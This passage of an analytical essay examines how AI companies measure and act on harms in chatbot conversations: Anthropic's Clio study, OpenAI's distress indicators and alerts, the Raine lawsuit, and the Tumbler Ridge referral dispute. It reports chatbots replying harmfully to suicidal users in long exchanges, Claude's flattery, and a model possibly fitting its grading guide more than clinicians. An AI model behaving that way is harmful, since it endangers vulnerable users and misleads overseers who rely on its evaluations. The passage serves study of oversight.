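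But clustering can only find what the summaries contain. If the model records only what each user asked for, the summaries will leave out any flattery in Claude's replies. An analyst should therefore run Clio with several questions, including some about how Claude behaved. She also has to recognise which of perhaps thousands of groups are worrying. Once she has found one, she can define it and track it with an ordinary indicator.

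### Objections and follow-up work

One objection is that the classifier reflects its designers' idea of autonomy. To set the boundaries between severity levels, a researcher rated examples made up by Claude Sonnet 4.5 until the model judged the boundaries clear. Other people might draw them elsewhere. For instance, the study assigns moderate potential for action distortion to one group of users who had Claude write entire news articles. Those articles may well be bad for readers, but it is less clear that they disempower the users who requested them.

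Sharma and colleagues partly address this in their definitions, which say that values are personal and that deferring to someone else is not harmful in itself. They have also published their instructions to the classifier, so others can change the definitions and compare the results. But the classifier usually has no information about a user's values, so in practice it relies heavily on how much the user delegates. People with different views of autonomy could label the same conversations, and Anthropic could report how much the resulting rates vary.

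Another objection is that a single conversation doesn't show later consequences. A user may follow Claude's advice to leave her husband and, a year later, be glad she did or regret it. Sharma and colleagues accept this limitation and recommend interviews, randomised trials and studies that follow users across conversations. Following users this way would require Anthropic to link months of a person's most private conversations, which is far more intrusive than rating each one separately.

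Outsiders also cannot repeat the study on the original conversations, because only Anthropic has them. They can apply the published instructions to public collections of chats, but people may use chatbots differently there. In August, Anthropic (2026) reported on a pilot that partly answers this objection. Teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The teams used Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, and saw only grouped results. Anthropic could review their work for privacy, confidential information, accuracy and material that might help people break its rules, but had no other say over their findings.

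None of the three teams repeated the disempowerment study, but the Stanford team studied a related question. It found that people delegated consequential tasks (those that affect others or are hard to undo) to Claude in more than half of conversations. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential for action distortion in about 0.9%. The samples differ, but most of the gap probably comes from the definitions. The Stanford team also found that people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations and usually adapted what Claude wrote. Delegating a consequential task is therefore a poor indicator of disempowerment by itself.

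The pilot also showed that a badly worded question can put conversations into misleading categories, and that the mistake is hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations. Anthropic's staff revise their questions over several weeks. The outside teams tested theirs on WildChat, a public collection of conversations, but some questions that worked there gave misleading results on Claude conversations.

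Imperial College London audited the privacy of the pilot's data and could not identify any users. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a local copy of Clio. They concluded that its layered protections are not enough without formal guarantees, and that the audit does not settle the privacy question.

Anthropic could check its classifiers more thoroughly by asking a random sample of users for permission to read a conversation. Some would refuse, perhaps especially those with the most sensitive conversations, so the sample would not be fully representative. It would still be a better check than 50 conversations from people who chose to give feedback.

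## ChatGPT and users in distress: indicators for rare and disputed signs

Anthropic's study estimated how common a harm was without identifying the users affected. OpenAI also needs to know about individuals, because someone who tells ChatGPT that she plans to kill herself may need help within the hour. An estimate for the whole service can be accurate despite many mistakes about individual people if those mistakes roughly cancel out, but nothing offsets a mistake in an alert about one person.

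### How many users show signs of distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated the share of weekly users who show signs of psychosis or mania, suicidal planning, or emotional reliance on the chatbot. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converted the first two shares into numbers of people that imply about 800 million weekly users. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). That update gave no new shares, so the 900 million column below assumes they had not changed.

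| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users | People, at 900 million users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 630,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.35 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.35 million | 0.03% |

Some people show more than one sign, so adding the rows would count them more than once. For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

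A weekly share doesn't show how many people go through a crisis in a year. If the same 0.15% of users talked about suicide every week, the yearly share would also be 0.15%, but if different users did so each week, it would be 7.8%. OpenAI would need to follow a fairly small group for months in the first case, and respond well once to each of a very large number of people in the second.

The shares are also sensitive to the monitor's mistakes. If it wrongly flagged 0.05% of users who show no signs of psychosis or mania and caught 80% of those who do, a measured share of 0.07% would mean a true share of about 0.025%, or 200,000 people. If it wrongly flagged only 0.01% and caught half of the real cases, the true share would be about 0.12%, or 960,000 people. OpenAI gives neither error rate. It says it has to tolerate some false positives to detect enough real cases, and its estimates may change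 materially.

These figures measure distress among users, not harm that ChatGPT causes. They would rise if more people in distress used ChatGPT, even if it helped them. In Health Tech World's *ChatGPT discloses data on users exhibiting suicidal ideation or psychosis symptoms*, Jason Nagata, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, who studies young adults' use of technology, points out that 0.07% can be quite a few people, and that AI can support mental health in some ways but has limitations.

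The rate at which ChatGPT replies badly to these users is a more direct indicator of harm. OpenAI estimates that its October update reduced such replies by 65% to 80%, but does not say how common they were before. A 65% reduction would leave about 42,000 people getting a bad reply each week if a tenth of the 1.2 million users with signs of suicidal planning had been getting one before, but only about 420 if one in a thousand had.

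### How OpenAI wrote the categories

OpenAI sets out its definitions in what it calls taxonomies, which are detailed guides to the features of sensitive conversations and of good and bad replies. Staff map the possible harms, begin to measure them, and ask outside experts to review the definitions. They then retrain the model and measure again. For severe mental illness, they started with psychosis and mania, which they regarded as relatively common emergencies with intense symptoms. Their existing work on suicide already covered the most acute form of depression.

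The emotional reliance category is meant to separate healthy use from an attachment that damages someone's relationships, well-being or obligations. This is hard to judge from a transcript. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user says they like talking to AI more than to real people, which could be a compliment, a joke or a sign of isolation, depending on what is happening in their life. Mania can be ambiguous too. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes a user who feels invincible after two nights without sleep and believes they can drive around the clock. At the time, ChatGPT might have treated this as play.

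More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors contributed to the October update. They wrote ideal replies, analysed and rated the models' replies, and advised on the general approach. Psychiatrists and psychologists also compared more than 1,800 replies from the new GPT-5 and older models in difficult conversations. OpenAI reports their results alongside two automated measures:

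| Type of conversation | Fall in bad replies in real use | Fall in bad replies according to clinicians | Acceptable replies in automated tests, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 39% | 27% to 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 42% | 50% to 97% |

The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o and found a smaller improvement than the automated measures showed over the August version of GPT-5. OpenAI had already said that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer poor replies than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies, so one would expect the comparison with GPT-4o to show the larger improvement.

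Their cases were particularly hard, which may account for some of the gap. OpenAI also uses the same taxonomies to train the model and to track its performance, so the model may have learned to satisfy the written guide somewhat better than it satisfies psychiatrists.

### What 71–77% agreement means for a threshold

The clinicians agreed with one another on whether a reply was desirable in 71% to 77% of cases. If half of the replies were undesirable, that corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of 0.42 to 0.54. OpenAI gives no equivalent figure for agreement on whether the user was in distress. That agreement might be higher for an explicit statement of suicidal intent and lower for emotional reliance.

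If every reply has a correct rating and clinicians make independent mistakes, equally often in each direction, then agreement of 71% to 77% between two clinicians means that each is right 82% to 87% of the time. A single clinician would therefore rate only 82% to 87% of replies as acceptable for a model that never gave a bad reply, and the model would fail a rule requiring at least 90%. Using the majority rating of three clinicians would raise accuracy to between 92% and 95%, and the model would pass.

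Random mistakes also make improvements look smaller. If clinicians are wrong 15% of the time and the true share of bad replies falls from 40% to 10%, their ratings will show a fall from 43% to 22%, so a true reduction of 75% would look like one of 49%. This could explain much of the gap between the clinicians and the automated measures, so the gap doesn't prove that the automated measures are too generous.

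Some replies may have no single correct rating. OpenAI acknowledges that experts sometimes disagree about the best reply. One psychiatrist might want ChatGPT to challenge a delusion directly, while another might prefer it to acknowledge the user's fear first. In such cases, adding raters would measure the disagreement more precisely but not resolve it, and someone at OpenAI would have to decide whether to accept a reply that, say, a quarter of psychiatrists object to.

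A threshold based on the change between models avoids part of this problem. If the same clinicians rate replies from the old and new models without knowing which is which, a strict clinician will be equally strict with both. OpenAI could then delay an update that does worse than its predecessor, even without agreement on the exact share of bad replies. A similar comparison would help with the user indicators. OpenAI warns that future figures may not be comparable with past ones because its tools will change, but it could apply the old and new definitions to one sample and publish both results.

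### The allegations in Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. Their *First Amended Complaint* alleges that OpenAI's moderation software scored every message and image he sent and flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them with confidence above 50% and 23 above 90%. Flags allegedly rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. Tech Policy Press's *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* quotes the same totals from the original complaint.

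The parents allege that OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation, even though the company could end conversations and send messages to human reviewers. If the figures are right, even a 90% threshold would have produced 23 alerts, so the problem was not an overly strict threshold. On the parents' account, no one was responsible for acting on the scores, so they served only as measurements and not as alerts.

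OpenAI had a process for escalating threats against other people to a small team of reviewers. Its August 2025 description of safeguards for self-harm lists supportive replies, automatic blocking and helplines, but no human review of conversations.

The complaint also cites OpenAI's documentation, according to which the company's moderation tool detects self-harm content with up to 99.8% accuracy. That would be a weak claim if it referred to ordinary traffic. OpenAI later estimated that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, so a monitor that never flagged anything would be 99.95% accurate.

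These are allegations, and some details may matter a great deal at trial. For example, OpenAI offers its moderation tool to outside developers, so a score calculated afterwards does not prove that the company had an alert at the time.

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI, in its answer, called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT caused it. OpenAI said that the chatbot had directed the teenager to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he'd had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it. Both sides' numbers could be correct. But if ChatGPT did direct him to help that often, it was detecting the danger, so poor detection is a less plausible explanation for the lack of human review.

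A San Francisco judge coordinated Raine with 12 other cases in January 2026 (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). OpenAI has asked people to reserve judgment because early filings often leave out relevant facts. The court was still organising the plaintiffs' lawyers in August, when Judge Ethan Schulman appointed four lead counsel (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). In October, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI separately over its safety claims. Four more private suits will probably join the coordinated cases (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

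### Scoring a message and scoring a history

The complaint alleges that the last image Raine uploaded, which showed his preparations, scored 0% for self-harm. A monitor that scores each image separately can easily miss its meaning, but anyone who had read the previous months of messages would have understood this one.

Repeated flags carry much more information than a single one. Suppose that 0.15% of users are at serious risk, and that in any week the monitor flags at least one message from half of them but from only 1% of other users. After one week with a flag, the chance that a user is at serious risk is about 7%. After two such weeks it is 79%, and after three it is over 99%.

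This calculation is too optimistic because it treats the weeks as independent. A novelist writing about suicide, or a nurse on a psychiatric ward, might trigger a flag every week for harmless reasons. Repeated flags are therefore a strong reason for a person to read the conversations, but a weaker reason to respond automatically.

The model's replies can also get worse as a conversation goes on. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT might suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that breaks its safety rules. As evidence, the complaint cites results from OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, according to which GPT-4o passed 100% of single-prompt tests involving requests for self-harm instructions, but only 73.5% of tests with longer exchanges.

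ChatGPT can now use some warning signs from a user's earlier conversations. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that a specialised model writes about these signs. ChatGPT uses the notes only when there is a serious safety concern, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time. In tests on difficult cases involving suicide and self-harm, OpenAI's latest updates improved safe replies by 50% within long conversations and, with the default model, by 39% across separate conversations.

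The result is hard to judge without the starting rates. A 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% safe replies to 60%, or from 60% to 90%, and the first would leave four times as many failures. The notes also contain errors, averaging 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy compared with 4.93 for relevance. A false note that a user is suicidal could affect later conversations for as long as OpenAI keeps it.

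### Who finds out

OpenAI's responses to signs of self-harm now range from a change in ChatGPT's reply to a message to someone the user knows:

| Who it covers | Who reviews the case | What may follow |
|---|---|---|
| All users | Nobody | A more careful reply, a crisis helpline or a switch to another model |
| Teenagers whose account is linked to a parent's | Trained reviewers | A notice to the parent, without access to the conversation |
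| Adults who have nominated a trusted contact | A small, specially trained team | A brief notice to the contact, without the transcript |

The switch to another model happens during the conversation. According to OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025), software first sent conversations that showed acute distress to slower reasoning models, and later sent some of them to GPT-5 Instant so that users would get help faster. The switch needs no human reviewer, so it can cover every user at any hour. A mistaken switch also does little harm, so its threshold can be looser than the one for messaging a user's parent.

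OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. Parents can link their account to a teenager's only with the teenager's permission. They get a notice by email, text message or push notification if the software and the reviewers both find possible signs of acute distress.

The trusted-contact feature followed in May 2026. As OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains, an adult user nominates another adult, who must accept within a week. If the software detects a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. The team then reviews the case, which OpenAI aims to do in under an hour. The contact learns only that self-harm came up in a worrying way. The American Psychological Association, which worked with OpenAI on the feature, supports it because contact with other people protects against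 suicide.

This path has most of what the complaint says was missing for Raine: a reviewer, a target time and a specific action. But ChatGPT warns the user before anyone has reviewed the case, so false alarms reach users even when reviewers later dismiss them. A user might then say less the next time. OpenAI acknowledges that a notice may not always reflect exactly what someone is going through, but doesn't say how many users have enrolled, how many notices it sends or how many are mistaken.

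The size of the review team gives some idea of the alert threshold. Suppose that 1% of the 1.35 million users a week with explicit signs of suicidal planning had a trusted contact, and that each case took ten minutes to review. The reviews would take 2,250 hours a week, which is 30 hours each for 75 reviewers. If the team is much smaller, either very few people have enrolled or the alert requires much stronger evidence than the published indicator does.

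The feature also depends on the user having someone to nominate. People whose closest relationship is with ChatGPT may be the least likely to nominate anyone, and users can remove their contact at any time.

In August 2025, OpenAI said it was not reporting users at risk of self-harm to the police, because what people tell ChatGPT is unusually private. It soon made an exception for minors. According to a statement quoted in *ChatGPT will now contact police if it detects “imminent harm” from user*, OpenAI will contact the authorities if harm to a user under 18 is imminent and it cannot reach the user's parents.

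The position for adults seems not to have changed. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) reserves police referrals for threats to others, and says that in the most serious cases of self-harm ChatGPT directs people to seek emergency help. A police visit can frighten someone in crisis, and fear of one may stop people from talking at all. But an adult who has no trusted contact and ignores the helplines has no further safeguard.

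### Testing the parental alerts

The best outside evidence on errors concerns the notices to parents. In August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, which it said would notify parents about dangerous conversations. Child safety experts quickly objected that the company should prove it could be trusted before such a product was accepted, according to *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* (Bonifacic, 2026).

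In its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute reports that testers opened more than a dozen new accounts linked to parents and explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating. No parent received an alert. The Institute rated ChatGPT an unacceptable risk for everyone under 18 and warned that the new mode could give parents false confidence. OpenAI disputes the findings and defends the way it links accounts, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026).

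Reading two alerts in 450 prompts as a detection rate exaggerates the failure, because not every prompt would justify an alert and a parent needs only one. Counting accounts is more informative. If 12 accounts each deserved an alert and none received one, the true alert rate for accounts like these is probably below about 22%, which is still very poor for explicit statements about suicide.

However, new accounts are an unusual test because they have no history, so a monitor that relies on repeated signs would have had little evidence to use. Reviewers may also have recognised some conversations as tests.

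A missing alert could mean that the software missed the signs, that a reviewer dismissed the case, or that the accounts were not properly linked. Outsiders cannot tell which. OpenAI could find the cause by planting its own test accounts and recording how far each case gets through the process. The share of planted cases that reach a parent within an hour would be a good control indicator, and OpenAI could publish it without revealing anything about real teenagers.

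### Counting crisis referrals under SB 243

California has passed one of the first state laws requiring chatbots that interact with minors to flag suicidal thoughts and redirect the user to emergency services, according to ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns*. The law, SB 243, also requires operators of companion chatbots (roughly, chatbots that can meet a user's social needs) to report how many times they refer users to crisis services.

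A count of referrals can show that a safeguard exists and that the operator uses it. A large service that reported no referrals would need to explain why. Beyond that, the count is hard to interpret because it leaves out the cases the safeguard missed. Suppose one company has 10,000 conversations that call for a referral and refers the user in 90% of them, while another has 30,000 and does so in 30%. Both will report 9,000 referrals, although the first missed 1,000 cases and the second missed 21,000.

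Companies could also increase the count of referrals by showing a helpline to students who are writing essays about suicide. And one person can receive many referrals. Based on OpenAI's account, Raine alone might have added more than 100.

A more useful report would give the share of users with explicit signs of suicidal intent who received a referral, estimated from a random sample labelled by people. It would also include how many different users received referrals and how many of them showed no sign of distress. These figures would not show whether anyone got help, so companies could also count how many users open the helpline link, and crisis lines could ask callers whether a chatbot had sent them.

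## The Tumbler Ridge account: when a flagged conversation goes to the police

OpenAI does not refer most self-harm cases to the police, but it does refer some users who may be planning to hurt other people. The best-known dispute over where to draw that line concerns a user in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, whose ChatGPT account OpenAI banned without referring her to the police. Nearly eight months later, on 10 February 2026, the 18-year-old killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then an educational assistant and five students at her former school.

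OpenAI's vice president of global policy gave the company's version of events in a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, on 26 February (O'Leary, 2026). In June 2025 an automated system detected the account. Human reviewers then decided whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police, because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning".

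The automated monitor successfully picked this account out of hundreds of millions, and the people who read the conversations thought them serious enough for a ban. A more sensitive monitor would not have changed what happened next, because that depended on the threshold for referral to the police, which people applied. Detection did fail later, when OpenAI discovered the user's second account only after her name became public.

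The requirement that the danger be imminent was probably the hardest part of the threshold to apply. Even if the reviewers were right that no attack was close in June, the user may still have been dangerous. A ban also normally ends the user's messages, so the company loses its best chance of noticing that the danger has grown. In practice, OpenAI had to judge a risk that stretched over many months from what it could see on one occasion.

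### From automated flag to police referral

In its April 2026 post on community safety, OpenAI describes the path that such a case now follows:

| Stage | Who or what decides | What may follow |
|---|---|---|
| Automated detection | Classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and tools that match known files | A flag |
| Review in context | Trained staff, who read the surrounding conversation and look for patterns over time | Dismissal, a ban or escalation |
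| In-depth investigation of a limited number of cases | Investigators who use structured criteria, with help from mental health and behavioural experts in difficult cases | A police referral, if the risk to others is imminent and credible |

OpenAI says it has people read the flagged cases because software may detect a worrying signal without identifying the user's intent, which is a sensible reason. Users can appeal a ban they think was a mistake, but they have no equivalent chance to object before OpenAI refers them to the police.

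A ban and a referral also require different evidence. Reviewers can decide on a ban by comparing what the user wrote with the rules. To decide on a referral, they have to predict what the user will do, and the transcript may contain little that helps. Most people who write about killing someone are presumably angry, joking or working on a story.

The post leaves out several things that an escalation path needs. It gives no time limit for any stage, although OpenAI aims to review cases for its trusted-contact feature in under an hour. It doesn't say how many cases reach each stage. It also doesn't say who makes the final decision when investigators disagree, which matters a great deal in the lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge.

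### What looser criteria change

O'Leary writes that OpenAI had revised its referral criteria several months before her letter, with advice from mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts. Reviewers can now refer a user who has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. She says that under the revised criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June 2025.

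The basic test seems to have changed very little, but the evidence that can satisfy it has changed. Geist's *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* quotes the earlier standard as an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", and OpenAI still requires the risk to be imminent and credible.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose investigators examine 10,000 accounts, and 100 of the users would go on to attack someone. Of these 100, 60% mention a target, 50% a means and 30% a time. Of the 9,900 harmless users, 20% mention a target, 20% a means and 5% a time. If the three are independent, a rule that requires all of them and a rule that requires any two give these results:

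| | All three required | Any two required |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers referred | 9 | 45 |
| Attackers missed | 91 | 55 |
| Harmless users referred | 20 | 554 |
| Share of referrals that concern attackers | 31% | 8% |

The strict rule misses nearly every attacker because few people spell out a whole plan. The looser rule finds 36 more attackers but also refers 534 more harmless people, or about 15 for each extra attacker. In reality, someone who names a target is probably more likely to give a time too, so a strict rule may miss slightly fewer attackers than this. OpenAI has not published its structured criteria, and they are unlikely to be as mechanical as either rule.

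Fifteen mistaken referrals may be acceptable for the chance to stop a killing, but only if the police can act on the referrals they receive, and their attention is limited. If they stopped half of the attacks when they received 29 referrals, but only a tenth when they received 599, both rules would prevent four or five attacks. The looser rule would expose hundreds more people to investigation without preventing more attacks.

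O'Leary's statement that OpenAI would refer the account today is weak evidence that the new criteria are better. Any rule that a company describes after a disaster is likely to cover that disaster, and the people applying it know what happened. A better test would be to mix the account with others flagged in June 2025, remove identifying details, and have reviewers who don't know which is which apply the new criteria. This would show whether they would refer this account to the police, and how many others they would refer.

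OpenAI did not answer when asked exactly when it had revised the criteria, according to Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*. If it revised them before the attack, it could have applied the new criteria to accounts it had recently banned for violence. A company that loosens a threshold for a severe harm should routinely recheck past cases, at least those that came close to meeting the old threshold.

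### The lawsuits and the disputed recommendation

By September 2026, victims and their families had brought 37 claims against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. On 21 September, the province of British Columbia and the local school board filed another claim in federal court in San Francisco. They want OpenAI to pay costs such as policing, health care and a replacement school, and they want the court to order changes in how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026).

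The province alleges that members of OpenAI's safety team recommended contacting the police, and that Altman and other leaders overruled them. It relies on whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, and no court has tested the allegation. The security writer Parminder Kumar Sharma (2026) explains in *B.C. sues OpenAI* that the province plans to amend its complaint once it obtains the chat logs.

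When the province sued, OpenAI had not yet responded to the substance of any of the Tumbler Ridge cases. It argues that courts in British Columbia should hear them. Its public position, stated in O'Leary's letter, is that what it could see in June 2025 did not meet its threshold. Both accounts could be partly true, because a company can conclude that a case falls short while some of its staff disagree.

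The remedy depends on which account is closer to the truth. If the reviewers applied the written criteria and reluctantly found that the case fell short, looser criteria would address the problem. If the reviewers thought the case qualified and executives decided otherwise, looser criteria may not help, because executives could still overrule them. OpenAI would then need a rule about who may overrule reviewers, and a written record of the reasons each time it happens.

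OpenAI could also decide in advance how many reviewers must recommend a referral, as it could for testers' objections to an update. One recommendation is probably not enough to involve the police when nearly all the cases are harmless, but it could be enough to require a review by someone outside the original team.

The province's first claim rests on *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*. In that 1976 case, California's Supreme Court held that a psychotherapist whose patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. According to Sharma, no court has applied such a duty to an AI company. A therapist knows the patient, can ask further questions and is trained to assess danger. OpenAI's reviewers have only text, though it may be extensive and include things the user would not tell a therapist.

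Another claim is that OpenAI publicly undertook to detect and refer threats, and then did so carelessly. If a court accepted this argument, a company that monitors conversations and publishes its referral policy could take on a legal risk that a company with no monitoring might avoid. A law that required all large providers to meet the same minimum standard would remove the advantage of not monitoring.

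Outsiders cannot judge whether the June 2025 decision was reasonable, because OpenAI has not released the conversations. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that the province's attorney general said the company had refused to share them with her government. Premier David Eby has said that the attack could have been prevented. He may be right, depending on what the messages contained and what the police could lawfully have done about them in the summer of 2025.

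### What 200 referrals can show

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the company did not say which countries were involved, how many cases concerned a specific victim, how many led to arrests or charges, or how many referrals it had made in earlier quarters. OpenAI also gave no total number of users or conversations to compare the referrals with.

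The figure shows that OpenAI regularly makes referrals to the police, at a little over two a day. Even if every referral was a mistake, OpenAI wrongly reported perhaps a few hundred people in three months, out of more than 900 million weekly users. That should reassure people who fear that the company already reports users in large numbers. But the figure doesn't show how many dangerous users OpenAI missed, and it changed its criteria because of missed cases.

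OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 28 emergency requests from governments for user data between January and June 2026, so OpenAI now volunteers information about possible violence far more often than governments urgently ask for data. In the same six months, it sent 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child sexual abuse, about 300 times the rate of its violence referrals. American law requires companies to report apparent abuse images. Software can often recognise a known image by matching the file, but it has nothing so definite to match when the concern is a possible future attack.

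OpenAI also said that its referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and linked to news reports of two cases, one about a farmer in Brazil and the other about cyberstalking in Florida. Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested* may describe the Florida case. It reports that a former financial analyst told ChatGPT in March that he would kill his ex-girlfriend by the end of the month, and recorded places she often went. Police arrested him after OpenAI reported him, and he received eight years' probation and two years of electronic monitoring.

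That referral seems to have worked, but the man had named a target and a deadline, so he might well have met the older criteria too. In the Brazilian case, the messages identified a victim and included questions about toxic substances. Neither case is good evidence about users who meet only the looser criteria, and a company will naturally choose its clearest successes as examples.

A rise in the next quarter's figure would be as hard to interpret as a rise in Meta's removals, since it could reflect more planned violence, a better monitor or more cautious reviewers. OpenAI could make the count more useful by also publishing how many cases it investigated, how long each took and what the police found. Following up a random 50 of 200 referrals would show, to within about 12 percentage points, what share police considered well founded. Outside experts could look for missed cases by reading a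 random sample of the investigations that ended without a referral.

OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover the second half of 2026. OpenAI says the reports will describe how well its safeguards work and include relevant data, but Rijo notes that it has not committed to any particular measure.

### The cost of acting: 54 days in Brazil

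The Brazilian case shows what may happen to someone after a referral. *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso* (Diniz, 2026) describes a 36-year-old farmer who wrote to ChatGPT for about two months. Police say his messages pointed to a plan to kill his eight-year-old son, attack other people and then take his own life. In one, he wrote that he had offered someone money to kill him and the boy.

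OpenAI told the FBI, which contacted the Brazilian authorities. The case reached the police in the state of Espírito Santo on 16 June 2026, and they arrested the man three days later, one day before they believed he would act. He spent 54 days in custody. Prosecutors had not charged him, and on 13 August a court released him because the investigation had taken too long. The release did not clear him, and he must wear an electronic tag and may not contact his son or the boy's mother.

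The head of the cybercrime unit said officers had confirmed everything the platform reported, according to InternetUA's *Бразильця заарештували після того, як він розповів ChatGPT, що хоче вбити сина* (2026), a Ukrainian version of the BBC's reporting. They found four bottles of unidentified substances at the man's home. He denies meaning to harm his son, and his lawyer says he was only talking nonsense to a chatbot. In September he still had not been charged, and investigators were waiting for laboratory results.

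Therefore, no one can say whether this referral was a success or a mistake, and that may not change. If the police did prevent a murder, nothing happened that would prove they were right. Hospitals have the same difficulty when an alert leads to treatment that prevents sepsis, but they can compare large groups of patients. Attacks by chatbot users are so rare that a similar comparison is unlikely to settle whether referrals work.

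If the man was dangerous, 54 days in custody is a small harm compared with the loss of a child's life, but if he wasn't, he lost almost two months of freedom over messages he may have thought were private. In the example above, the looser rule referred about 15 more harmless people for each extra attacker it found. Holding each of them for 54 days would add up to about 810 days of wrongful detention per extra attacker, while a short police visit to each would mean about 15 awkward conversations instead.

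OpenAI doesn't control which of these happens. Brazilian law sets no fixed limit on this kind of detention before trial, and police elsewhere may do more or less with the same information, so a single worldwide threshold has very different consequences in different countries. OpenAI could reasonably require stronger evidence where a mistaken referral is likely to lead to long detention or mistreatment, but people there would then be less protected from real attackers.

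The handover can also lose context. Rijo reports that the man's lawyer argues OpenAI gave investigators only what his client had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, the police had less context than OpenAI's reviewers, who are supposed to read the surrounding conversation. The meaning of a remark about poison depends on whether the user raised it unprompted or was answering a question in a role-play. Sending both sides would make the evidence easier to judge and reveal little more about the user.

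Milder responses could reduce the number of cases where OpenAI must choose between a ban and the police. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation when a user appears fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may temporarily pause the account if this happens several times. Since July, OpenAI has also alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates their teenager's account over violence. These measures can have lower thresholds, but they can't replace a police referral when someone is about to attack, and abruptly ending a conversation might make an isolated person angrier.

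### Should the law require companies to report?

When the attack took place, Canadian privacy law did not require private companies to report troubling behaviour to the police. In *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada’s AI Accountability Gap*, Danielle Giansante argues that it is a mistake to leave the decision to the companies. Banks must report transactions that may involve money laundering or terrorism, and health professionals have duties to report patients who seriously threaten others. AI companies set their own thresholds and face no penalty for getting them wrong, which she thinks will continue to favour inaction. Eby makes a similar argument and wants one minimum reporting threshold for all companies across Canada.

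The comparison with banks is useful, but chatbot companies lack an intermediary that banks have. In Canada, banks send their reports to a financial intelligence agency, which analyses them before passing anything to the police. If the law punished chatbot companies for missed cases but not for needless reports, they would have good reason to report almost anything doubtful, and the police would have to sort through it all.

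Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, opposes lower reporting thresholds on privacy grounds. He warns that if the standard is too low, users could face police investigations or worse over what they write in private. He also doubts that a duty to report would stay limited to chatbots, since technology companies also handle emails, text messages and stored documents. Geist accepts that reporting the Tumbler Ridge account would have been better in hindsight, but thinks OpenAI should be judged on its process and whether the company followed it.

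BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* quotes the technology commentator Amber Mac, who rejects the comparison with email because chatbots are designed to be agreeable and persuasive. The difference is real, since an email service does not answer its users or encourage them, but it is a stronger argument for changing how chatbots respond to violent talk than for reporting more of their users. People may also confide more in something that answers sympathetically, which would make the conversations both more informative and more private.

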